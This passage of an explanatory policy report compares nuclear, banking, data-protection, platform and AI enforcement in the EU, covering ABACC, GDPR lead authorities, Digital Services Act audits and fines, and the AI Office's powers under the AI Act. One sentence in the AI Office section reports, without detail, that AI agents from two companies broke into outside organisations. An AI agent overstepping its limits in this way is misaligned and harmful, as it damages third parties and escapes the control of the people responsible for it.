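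The arrangement is still unfinished. In June 2026 the European Union noted that consultations with the states planning such submarines had continued. Once the text is ready, the IAEA's Director General will send it to the Board. In its statement *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna supports this process and opposes any parallel one, which it says could expose technical work to political influence. Australia is not neutral, since its own submarines will need a similar arrangement.

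The Board stage could reopen the question of the protocol. The Rio Times reported that unnamed diplomats in Vienna thought approval would be difficult unless Brazil gave up some of its old positions. They expected that Brazil would almost certainly need something like an additional protocol to guarantee inspection of the places that handle the fuel and the reactor. This is only a forecast, but it is plausible, because a Board that lets material out of normal safeguards will want to know that there is no secret plant to receive it.

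No decision is needed soon. Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* that the submarine is now 13 years late and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. The land-based prototype will need fuel before the submarine does, so it will probably require a decision first.

### Why no other region has followed

ABACC is still the newest regional nuclear inspectorate, more than 30 years after it began work, although others have been proposed. In the 1990s experts discussed an "Asiatom" for East Asia, and ABACC's supporters have recommended its model for the Middle East. Seger and Lozova, in *Undergirding the IAEA*, suggest regional agreements in Southeast Asia and Africa to reduce the workload of the IAEA, which expects more reactors, new reactor types and more plants being dismantled. They note that seven of Southeast Asia's 11 states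 were considering nuclear power. In Africa, the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the continent already provides for a body with verification duties.

Africa and Southeast Asia have too few nuclear plants to keep a regional inspectorate busy. South Africa has Africa's only working nuclear power station, and Southeast Asia has none. In Africa, inspectors from other countries would mostly be inspecting South Africa. A regional body would also save the IAEA little work, because the agency spends most of its effort where there is a lot of nuclear material.

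The Middle East and East Asia have stronger reasons to want mutual inspections but much less of the trust that Argentina and Brazil had built before ABACC. CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank, attributes ABACC's durability to its distance from the foreign ministries, stable groups of technical experts, equal inspection rights and a shared interest in avoiding an arms race. Equal inspection rights would be hard to arrange in East Asia, where China has nuclear weapons and Japan does not, or in the Middle East, where Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

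Euratom was inspecting plants before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and Argentina and Brazil created ABACC before they joined it. Both groups could therefore make a role for their regional system one of their conditions for accepting IAEA safeguards. Almost every other country has since accepted those safeguards on its own, so a new regional body would cost its members money and subject them to a second set of inspectors, with no guarantee that the IAEA would send fewer of its own.

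## The EU moves technology enforcement from member states to the Commission, 2014 to 2026

In most fields, the EU wrote the rules and national authorities enforced them. Nuclear material was long an exception, and the Commission has also investigated cartels itself since the 1960s. Since 2014 the EU has tried four other ways of dividing enforcement, for banks, personal data, online platforms and AI.

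### Mixed teams for large banks

During the euro crisis, governments stopped trusting one another's bank supervisors, some of whom had overlooked weak banks at home. On 4 November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) began supervising the euro area's most important banks, mainly those with more than €30 billion in assets. These banks, about 120 in all, held more than 80 percent of the area's banking assets. National authorities continued to supervise the thousands of smaller banks, but the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them.

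Each large bank has a joint supervisory team led by an ECB official, usually from outside the bank's home country. The members come from the ECB and the national authorities. At a large Italian bank, for example, Italian supervisors who know its borrowers might work under a Dutch coordinator. The team examines the bank's capital, loans and management, then drafts decisions for a board on which every national supervisor has a seat. The decisions take effect unless the ECB's Governing Council objects. Unlike the joint teams of Euratom and the IAEA, which had nobody in charge, these teams clearly answer to the ECB. In 2019 the Court of Justice confirmed that the task belongs to the ECB, rejecting a German development bank's argument that German authorities could supervise it well enough.

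The ECB still relies heavily on national staff. The European Court of Auditors found in 2016 that national authorities led most on-site inspections and supplied most of the inspectors.

Dividing supervision by subject caused a worse problem. The ECB supervises banks' financial soundness, but national authorities kept responsibility for checks on money laundering. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV, a Latvian bank under direct ECB supervision, of large-scale money laundering, and the bank collapsed within two weeks. The EU has since created a separate anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt, which is due to start supervising the riskiest firms directly in 2028.

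### The home country leads on personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, left enforcement to the member states. To spare companies 27 separate investigations, it made the authority of the country where a firm has its European headquarters the "lead authority". A complaint from an Austrian about Facebook goes through these steps:

1. The Austrian authority passes it to the Irish one, because Facebook's owner, Meta, has its European headquarters in Dublin.
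2. The Irish authority investigates and writes a draft decision.
3. The other authorities concerned have four weeks to object.
4. If Ireland rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by vote.

Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok also chose Ireland, so the data protection authority of a country of about five million people became the lead regulator for much of the industry. By the end of 2021 it had received just under 1,000 cross-border complaints in this role, and more than a third were still open. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, looked only at major cases. It counted 164 in 2021, and 98 percent had no final decision. The Irish authority disputed this account. Part of the difference is that many ordinary complaints end in a settlement, which is little evidence of how fast the authority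 can finish a large investigation.

Three of those investigations show both the delay and the other countries' dissatisfaction with the results:

| Case | Time to final decision | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information for users | 2 years 9 months | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for targeted advertising | 4 years 7 months | €28–36 million | €210 million |
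| Facebook, data transfers to the United States | 2 years 9 months | None | €1.2 billion |

In each case the other authorities objected and the Board overruled Ireland. The other authorities could correct a lenient draft, but they had to wait years for Ireland to produce one. Ireland eventually became a heavy enforcer, fining technology companies about €4 billion by mid-2025.

The EU responded by setting deadlines in a regulation adopted in November 2025, which applies from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases. The Irish draft decision on Facebook's advertising took about 40 months, so even the 27-month limit would have required it about a year earlier. The regulation does not change which authority leads, so Ireland will have to meet the deadlines while remaining responsible for the same companies.

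### Platforms divided by size

The Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content, advertising and other risks on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. Under the 2020 proposal, the Commission would have intervened mainly when a national authority failed to act. Having seen the Irish backlog, governments decided in 2021 to put the Commission in charge of the largest services from the start.

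Only the Commission enforces the special duties of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These duties include assessing risks to society and paying for independent audits. The largest platforms also have the same ordinary duties as smaller ones. The "digital services coordinator" in a platform's home country can enforce these ordinary duties unless the Commission has opened a case on the same matter. For smaller platforms, the home country's coordinator is in charge of enforcement.

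The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million almost two years after opening the case. The fine took well under half as long as the Facebook advertising case, but only about a year less than the WhatsApp case. One fine is too little to show that the Commission is faster, especially as the Commission left other parts of the X investigation open.

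National enforcement started late. In May 2025, 15 months after the deadline, the Commission took Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Poland, Portugal and Spain to court because they had not appointed a coordinator or had not given it the necessary powers.

### The AI Act's original split

The AI Act of 2024 distinguishes between models and the systems built on them, such as chatbots or software that ranks job applicants. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. The act left most AI systems to national "market surveillance authorities", which usually check the safety of products such as toys and lifts. They have no lead authority, and each can act against a system sold in its own country. This avoids a bottleneck like Ireland's but lets 27 authorities interpret the same rule differently.

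When the same company built both a chatbot and its underlying model, it was less clear whether the AI Office or national authorities had jurisdiction. Article 75 gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems but did not expressly exclude the national authorities. An Italian authority could have argued that it could still open its own case about ChatGPT.

### What changed in July 2026

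The Commission proposed to settle this in November 2025, in a package meant to simplify the AI Act. Parliament approved the amended text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before enforcement began.

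The new Article 75 makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two kinds of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, so a company cannot avoid central supervision by having one subsidiary build the model and another the chatbot. The second is systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, whoever built the model.

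National authorities keep four kinds of system even when one company made both the system and the model:

- systems related to products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and cars
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water supply and road traffic
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, where the act already assigns these to a specialised supervisor
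- systems for the administration of justice

These exceptions do not apply to systems inside the largest platforms. The AI Office's competence also stops at the corporate group: it covers a company that uses an AI system only if that company, or another in its group, also provides the system. Some invented examples show how this works:

| What needs supervision | Who supervises |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
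| The model developer's own chatbot | AI Office |
| A bank that uses this chatbot to answer customers | National authority |
| A recruitment tool that a start-up builds on someone else's model | National authority |
| The same tool, integrated into a very large platform | AI Office |
| A diagnostic device from the model's developer | National authority |
| A translation system that an EU agency uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

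ChatGPT now qualifies on both grounds. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine. Its oversight is now divided within the Commission, with one team enforcing the Digital Services Act and the AI Office enforcing the AI Act. According to the regulation's preamble, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, considers this institutional gap the main one remaining and recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments.

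### What national authorities still do

National authorities must cooperate actively with the AI Office on cases that are no longer theirs and assist with its inspections. If a company obstructs an inspection, they call in the police where necessary. The national market surveillance authority must also assist when an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system. It can investigate on the AI Office's behalf, under its own national law, or lend the Office experts.

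In return, the AI Office has to keep them informed:

- It passes on reports of serious incidents to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.
- It sends the same authority a copy of any request for information and tells it before an inspection.
- It gives notice before it restricts a system or takes it off a national market.

A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to look into it. The request must name the company, describe the facts and give solid reasons. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying that it will act or explaining why it won't. If it refuses, the national authority cannot take over the case under the AI Act. Under data protection law, by contrast, any authority may impose emergency measures in its own country for up to three months without waiting for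 the lead authority.

### How many countries are ready

Member states had to appoint their AI authorities by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, most were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, and many were still behind a year later.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published the clearest count of national authorities on 17 June 2026. Nine countries had appointed both kinds that the act requires, one for market surveillance and one to oversee the bodies that certify AI systems: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12, including France and Germany, had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. The remaining six had neither authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

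Official lists gave a lower figure. Each country needs a single point of contact, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight on the Commission's list in March. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision. The list omits Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the institute counts as ready, so it probably lags behind national law. Requests to the AI Office must go through the contact point, so a country without one cannot use the procedure as the regulation describes it.

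*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) gives a much higher figure, mapping 72 bodies in 30 European countries, 41 of them for market surveillance. The higher count does not mean that most countries are ready. The map includes Austria, for example, where the opposition Greens (Grüne, 2026) complained on 30 July that the government had neither named an authority nor presented a bill.

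Even an appointed authority may not be able to handle every case. Denmark's law took effect in August 2025, yet a year later B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country had no national supervisor for the rules then taking effect. The law may not have covered the new transparency duties, which were the newspaper's main subject. The best estimate is therefore that about a third of member states had formally appointed authorities by mid-2026, and that fewer had authorities able to handle every case. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that by 18 November member states were at least sharing experiences of market surveillance at a meeting of the AI Board, where their representatives coordinate.

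The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to court. Germany suggested extending the deadline or pausing before bringing such cases, and Ireland wanted governments to consider this, according to the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). The delay has done less damage than it might have because the July regulation also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But the bans on the most harmful practices and the duty to label deepfakes already apply, and for most AI systems only a national authority can enforce them.

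### The case for central enforcement

The strongest argument for the AI Office is that few people can test an advanced model, and AI companies pay them far more than a regulator does. Uuk cites a *New York Times* report that the office had about 40 people in its AI safety unit in autumn 2026. Divided among 27 countries, they would come to one or two each. Even together they are a small team, and the new rules provide for "adequate resources" only as far as the EU budget allows. The Commission can charge the largest platforms a yearly fee for supervising them, but it can recover its costs under Article 75 only from companies that have broken the rules.

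Central enforcement also means that a company answers one set of questions about its chatbot, and that a foreign government or a future global inspectorate would have one office to contact. American uranium suppliers wanted Euratom to be a single counterpart of this kind in 1957. The advantage is only partial, because national authorities are still responsible for the start-up's recruitment tool, even if the fault lies in the model, which only the AI Office can examine.

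The evidence on speed is mixed. The Irish cases show how long a national lead authority can take, but the Commission needed two years for its first platform fine. National authorities can also move quickly when they do not have to wait for a lead authority. OpenAI had no European headquarters in March 2023, so Italy's data protection authority could act on its own. It blocked ChatGPT at the end of that month, four months after the chatbot's release, and OpenAI added privacy information and age checks within weeks.

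### The case for national enforcement

National officials know the local language, courts and public bodies. A Polish jobseeker who suspects that an AI system unfairly rejected an application will find it easier to complain in Warsaw than in Brussels. The regulation reflects part of this argument by leaving hospitals' devices, power grids and courts to national supervisors and by requiring their help with public authorities' data. The mixed banking teams go further, because national staff work on each case from the beginning, whereas Article 75 allows the AI Office to invite national staff but does not require it.

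Legitimacy is another concern. If the AI Office withdraws a popular chatbot from the Dutch market, the Dutch authority will have been notified but will have had no vote, and Dutch politicians will have to explain a decision they could not influence. On the Data Protection Board, by contrast, national authorities can outvote the lead authority, as they did in Meta's cases.

The most serious objection is that the Commission is a political body. It negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies it supervises are based, and the two roles can conflict. In September 2025, according to press reports, the Commission delayed a planned competition fine on Google for several days after its trade commissioner raised concerns. It then fined the company €2.95 billion. The ECB and the data protection authorities are independent by law, and the AI Act requires national AI authorities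 to be independent too. The AI Office is part of a Commission department, so Article 75 moved supervision of the most prominent AI systems from independent authorities to officials who answer to a commissioner.

National authorities have conflicts of interest too. Ireland depends on the taxes and jobs of the companies it regulates, and critics have long suspected that this made it cautious, though slow procedures and a shortage of staff could explain much of the delay. When there are several authorities, one can object if another is too lenient, but under Article 75 of the AI Act a national authority can only ask the AI Office to act.

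Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reported in September that some experts want to move enforcement from the Commission to a European digital agency. An agency could put more distance between investigators and trade negotiators. But EU case law going back to 1958 limits how much discretion the Commission can delegate to an agency, and deciding whether an AI company has done enough about a risk requires a lot of discretion.

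## EU technical inspection of online platforms, 2022 to 2026

To judge whether a company has done enough about a risk, the Commission needs people who can examine the company's technology. The Digital Services Act, which became law in late 2022, gave the Commission the power to inspect the algorithms of the largest online platforms and search engines. In 2023 the Commission opened a technical centre to help with this work. By early December 2026 it had fined three companies under the act, including the online marketplace Temu. The most concrete evidence it announced in the Temu case came from buying chargers and baby toys, not from inspecting an algorithm.

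### The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

The Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) in Seville on 18 April 2023, according to BayFOR's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023). ECAT is part of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. Technology Times put its planned staff at 30 to 40 people. The staff includes data scientists, AI experts, social scientists and lawyers, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission inaugurates European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency*.

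ECAT helps the Commission officials who can open cases and impose fines, but it has no power to do either itself. The centre's *About ECAT* (2026) lists three kinds of help: inspecting algorithmic systems, running technical tests on them, and advising on how regulators and researchers can get data. Much of the centre's work concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees.

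Testers can examine a platform from outside or from inside. Outside testers can, for example, create accounts that pose as 13-year-olds and record what appears. This needs no help from the company, but it reveals only what the platform showed those accounts. Inside testers work with design documents, code and usage data, which can show how often real teenagers saw the same videos. However, the company holds these records and knows better than the testers what is missing from them.

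Outsiders can't tell how much ECAT has contributed to particular cases. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), which studied the Commission's case against X, found the enforcement process largely opaque because few documents on methods, sources and results are public.

The JRC has a much longer history in nuclear inspection. It grew out of the joint nuclear research centre provided for in the Euratom Treaty, and it still builds tools for Euratom's inspectors. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (Joint Research Centre, May 2026) describes new software for reviewing surveillance video from nuclear plants. Inspectors in Luxembourg must review thousands of hours of footage recorded between their visits. They train the software to pick out the periods when something relevant may have happened, then check those themselves. In the JRC's example, this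 cut the number of events to review over six months from 700 to 11.

The JRC says that the software still detects everything that matters and that inspectors test each model at length before relying on it. But the JRC does not publish the rate of missed events, which outsiders would most want to know because a single diversion among the 689 discarded events would defeat the system.

ECAT has less control over its evidence than its colleagues in nuclear safeguards. Euratom's software analyses pictures from cameras that inspectors installed and sealed, while ECAT studies recommender systems that platforms own and can change overnight.

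### From self-assessment to inspection

The act's tools start with the company's own account of its risks and move towards direct access by outsiders:

1. Each year, a platform assesses the risks that its service creates, such as the spread of illegal goods or harm to children, and takes measures to reduce them. It must also do this before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
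2. An independent firm audits the platform once a year. The platform chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and publishes the report. If it rejects a recommendation, it has to explain why.
3. The Commission can request information, either informally or by a binding decision.
4. Its officials can inspect the company's premises, copy records, seal rooms and have staff explain how the algorithms work. They can bring outside experts.
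5. The Commission can order a company to preserve documents and to explain its databases and algorithms or give access to them.
6. Researchers can obtain data to study these risks. For internal data, they apply to the authority in the platform's home country, which vets them and passes the request to the company.

The Commission has used some of these tools far more than others. Its case log, updated on 6 November 2026, shows that it sent information requests to 17 services on a single day in January 2024. A year later the Commission ordered X to preserve documents, answer questions and open some of its APIs, the interfaces through which outside software can query a platform. The log mentions no inspections of premises, although it covers only the main steps, so an unlisted inspection is possible. Euratom's inspectors, by contrast, visit plants routinely.

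A company that refuses an inspection risks a fine of up to 1 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover. The Commission can add up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for every day of refusal, so refusing for a whole year could cost up to 6 percent of yearly turnover, the same as the maximum fine for breaking the act's main rules.

Researchers depend on the company more than officials do. The company can ask the authority to change a request that would endanger trade secrets or security. Even public data can be hard to get, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X partly for obstructing researchers' access to it.

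### What the auditors found

KPMG, which audits some of the platforms, counted negative opinions, meaning failed audits, for 18 of the 19 services in the first round. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, which KPMG staff wrote for Compact, gives the figures for the second round.

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services in scope | 19 | 23 |
| Reports published by early December | 19 | 21 |
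| Negative overall opinions | 18 (95 percent) | 19 (90 percent) |
| Better results | Wikipedia | Stripchat, Snapchat |
| Reports missing | None | Temu, XNXX |

A single negative conclusion on one duty makes the whole opinion negative, so these results look harsher than they are. The auditors were lenient on the duties to assess and reduce risks, which are the core of the act. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that only X received any negative conclusion on these duties. Four other services, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, received no conclusion on their main risk duties.

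The auditors explained these gaps by saying that the Commission was already investigating. An industry group of large accounting firms had advised its members that in such cases the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for the omissions. At Facebook, the accounting firm EY skipped 14 provisions, even though it reported that the company had cooperated fully. Auditors have some reason to fear contradicting a later Commission decision, but skipping provisions has the perverse effect of reducing outside scrutiny wherever the Commission suspects a violation.

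Holznagel also objects to how the auditors checked the remaining duties. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on what the law means, so for Facebook the auditors used the act's own wording as their standard and added Meta's definitions where it had any. For example, the act requires a "timely" decision on a user's complaint, which Meta had defined as one made within 72 hours. Such an audit can establish whether Facebook meets that deadline, but not whether the deadline is short enough to satisfy the act.

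The auditors were even more cautious about algorithms. EY examined the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system and confirmed that its main parameters matched the public description. But it declined to give an opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms because, it said, algorithms can have biases and do not always work as intended. Holznagel argues that these risks are a reason to test the algorithms.

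The law is partly at fault. The act requires platforms to assess risks to public health or civic debate but does not specify how large a risk is acceptable, and the Commission's detailed rules on audits mostly concern procedure. Deloitte, another of the auditing firms, reports in *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* that platforms interpreted the same terms differently, which led to large differences in their benchmarks.

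The Commission took a more favourable view. One of its officials told MLex that the auditors had done the first round "diligently", that it was largely a success, and that many companies were already correcting their own faults. No earlier law had required comparable audits of social media companies, and these audits made public internal rules such as Meta's 72-hour rule. That is progress in transparency, but it does not answer Holznagel's point that the auditors mostly checked paperwork.

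### X changes its auditor

X's first audit shows that a stricter approach was possible. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, did not belong to the accounting industry's group and gave conclusions despite the Commission's investigation. According to Albert, the firm found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender system, content moderation and advertising. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never produced it.

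X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, arguing that they might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. For the second round of audits it hired BDO, which followed industry practice by giving no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Only one other service, AliExpress, changed auditors that year.

The act has safeguards against auditors becoming too close to their clients. Auditors may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters for a year before or after the audit, charge a fee that depends on the result, or stay for more than ten years. These rules address the conflicts of interest that accounting firms are known for, but a platform can still drop an auditor after one bad report, which a nuclear plant operator cannot do to an inspector. Three firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits, and all three could see what happened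 to FTI. Albert doesn't show that any of them softened an opinion to keep a client, and their shared caution about legal liability could explain the same results.

### The Temu case

The Commission does not have to accept an auditor's view, and in its case against Temu it did the checking itself. It designated the Chinese-owned marketplace as a very large platform on 31 May 2024 and sent information requests on 28 June 2024 and 11 October, then opened formal proceedings on 31 October. It issued preliminary findings on 28 July 2025, which gave Temu the chance to see the file and reply. On 28 May 2026, 23 months after the first request, it fined the company €200 million.

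The European Commission fined Temu because its 2024 risk assessment was inadequate. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the assessment relied on general information about online shopping, not on evidence about Temu's own site, and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It also failed to examine properly whether Temu's recommender system and influencer promotions could spread these products.

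To test the second point, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products on Temu. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had small parts that could come off and choke a child. Customs and product safety authorities in the member states also reported high failure rates for the same kinds of products. The announcement gives no exact percentages or sample sizes. Because the testers selected certain kinds of product, the results don't show how much of Temu's whole range is illegal, but the Commission only needed to show that Temu's own estimate was far too low.

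The Commission compared Temu's figures with a measurement that the company did not control, much as nuclear inspectors do when they reweigh a drum. The finding about the recommender system required less evidence. Officials could see from the report that Temu had not done the analysis properly, and they did not have to prove that the algorithm promoted dangerous toys.

NTD's *EU Fines Temu $232 Million* reported that Temu called the fine disproportionate. In a statement quoted by the website Moedani, Temu added that the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems. Temu has a point, since the assessment was about two years old by the time of the fine. But if companies could escape a penalty by improving their next report, they would have little reason to take the first one seriously.

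On 26 October 2026, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct the violation. Temu promised an analysis specific to its platform, with reliable measures of whether its precautions work, and has four months to produce an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). The plan also covers the recommender system and sellers who manipulate it.

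On 17 November the Commission also issued preliminary findings on whether Temu does enough to keep illegal goods off its site. It criticised weak product checks, content moderation and penalties for sellers (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). By then, almost two and a half years after the first request, it had reached a final decision on Temu's paperwork but not on the products.

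### Slow cases and vague standards

The other two fines took longer:

| Company | First request | Preliminary findings | Fine | Months from request to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | October 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million, December 2025 | 26 |
| AliExpress | November 2023 | June 2025 | €550 million, July 2026 | 32 |
| Temu | June 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million, May 2026 | 23 |

Euratom's inspectorate was much faster in the 1990 case of the Lingen fuel plant, when the Commission imposed its sanction 11 weeks after the plant reported the lost uranium. The facts were undisputed, and the rules on records and export notices were precise. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission first has to decide what counts as a "diligent" risk assessment and then defend that decision in court.

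Each decision makes the next one easier. The decision to fine Temu established that general information about an industry is not enough for a risk assessment. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, Sarah K (2026) of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes a similar step in a case about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because it had not taken enough account of outside evidence. The findings against Meta are preliminary, but they give auditors the kind of standard they said they lacked.

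Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, has rejected criticism that the Commission is slow, telling the European Parliament in 2025 that it was taking "swift and decisive action" (Virkkunen's written answer). The best example to support her claim would be TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened a case and threatened emergency measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later and made a binding promise in August. The Commission can evidently act quickly when a feature is new and the company is willing to give it up.

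The Commission has been slower with harm that is already widespread. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X used the company's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse and argues that the duty to assess risks should have helped prevent this. The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026, but its log listed no findings by early November.

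The case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram is similar. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and EY then withheld its conclusions on how the two services managed risk. The Commission issued its first findings on the scams on 3 December 2026. By then Meta had written four yearly assessments, and the risk had remained largely unchanged throughout, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). If that is right, neither the assessments nor the audits did much to protect people from losing money to scams.

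Politics may explain some of the delay. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, written before the first fine, blames both the complexity of the law and tensions with the United States. US pressure continued in September 2026, when the government announced that it would join X's court challenge to its fine (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). Both fines for poor risk management have gone to Chinese-owned marketplaces, while similar cases against Meta are still open. This fits the political explanation, but a simpler one is that the marketplace cases were easier to prove, because a laboratory can show in an afternoon that a charger is dangerous and no comparable test exists for whether an endless feed of videos harms teenagers.

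### A small technical staff

The Commission had about 81 people working on the act in 2024 and wanted to hire 60 more (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission ramping up digital platform enforcement*). By November 2026 its list of the largest services had grown to 28, including ChatGPT. If ECAT has the 30 to 40 people originally planned, it has little more than one person per service, and some of its staff do long-term research.

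Lack of money does not seem to be the main problem. Enforcement in 2025 cost about €15 million less than planned, including roughly €8 million in unspent staff costs, according to a Politico report quoted by the campaigner Jan Penfrat, who concludes that the Commission has trouble hiring. The Commission can make up for some of the staff shortage by paying outsiders, as it did for the test purchases on Temu, but this is harder for algorithms, which few outsiders can test.

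The Commission's AI Office has the same problem and fewer people. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act started with a larger staff and years of experience from competition cases.

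## The AI Office gains and first uses its powers, 2024 to 2026

The Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024, a few months before the AI Act became law. The Act's duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Office could only ask for their cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, test models and fine companies that refuse. It sent its first formal requests that month and more in the autumn, after AI agents from two companies broke into outside organisations.

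The Office works under one set of rules for general-purpose models and another, added by the July 2026 amendment, for the chatbots and other AI systems that it supervises in place of national authorities. Only the rules for systems allow inspectors to enter a company's offices.

### Which models pose systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test those models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, chemical and nuclear incidents, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI among the systemic risks.

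The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model's weights) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP,

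more than twice the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same data comes to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and stays below it. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips reach the threshold in about 29 days.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than expected for a model above the threshold. The Commission can also put models below the threshold in the same class.

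AI companies calculate their own compute figures. A uranium plant also reports its own figures, but Euratom can compare them with the sender's records and weigh the drums of uranium. In November 2026 the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

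Most of the leading companies have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to meet the duties. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta has not signed, according to Christoph. The Commission has promised to place more trust in signatories. Other companies can expect more requests for information and must show in another way that they comply.

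### From questions to recall

For models, the act provides four main powers:

1. Under Article 91, the Office can request documents and other information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can do this itself or appoint independent experts.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the company to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. It can also have the company restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it.
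4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the company up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Christoph estimates that 3 percent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph puts the limit at 1 percent for a company that withholds information or refuses access, but Article 101 applies the 3 percent limit to both offences. This matters to an inspectorate because a lower fine for refusing a test would tempt a company to refuse if its model was likely to fail.

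The Office does not have to use these powers in order. Before it evaluates a model or requires measures, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make the company's promises in that dialogue binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. To do so, it needs only an initial finding that the company has broken the rules and a risk of serious damage.

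A recall works well when the company runs the model on its own servers, because it can switch off access for European customers. It works badly when anyone can download the model's weights, because the company can remove the file from its website but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded. Euratom's most severe sanction, taking away a firm's nuclear material, does not have this weakness.

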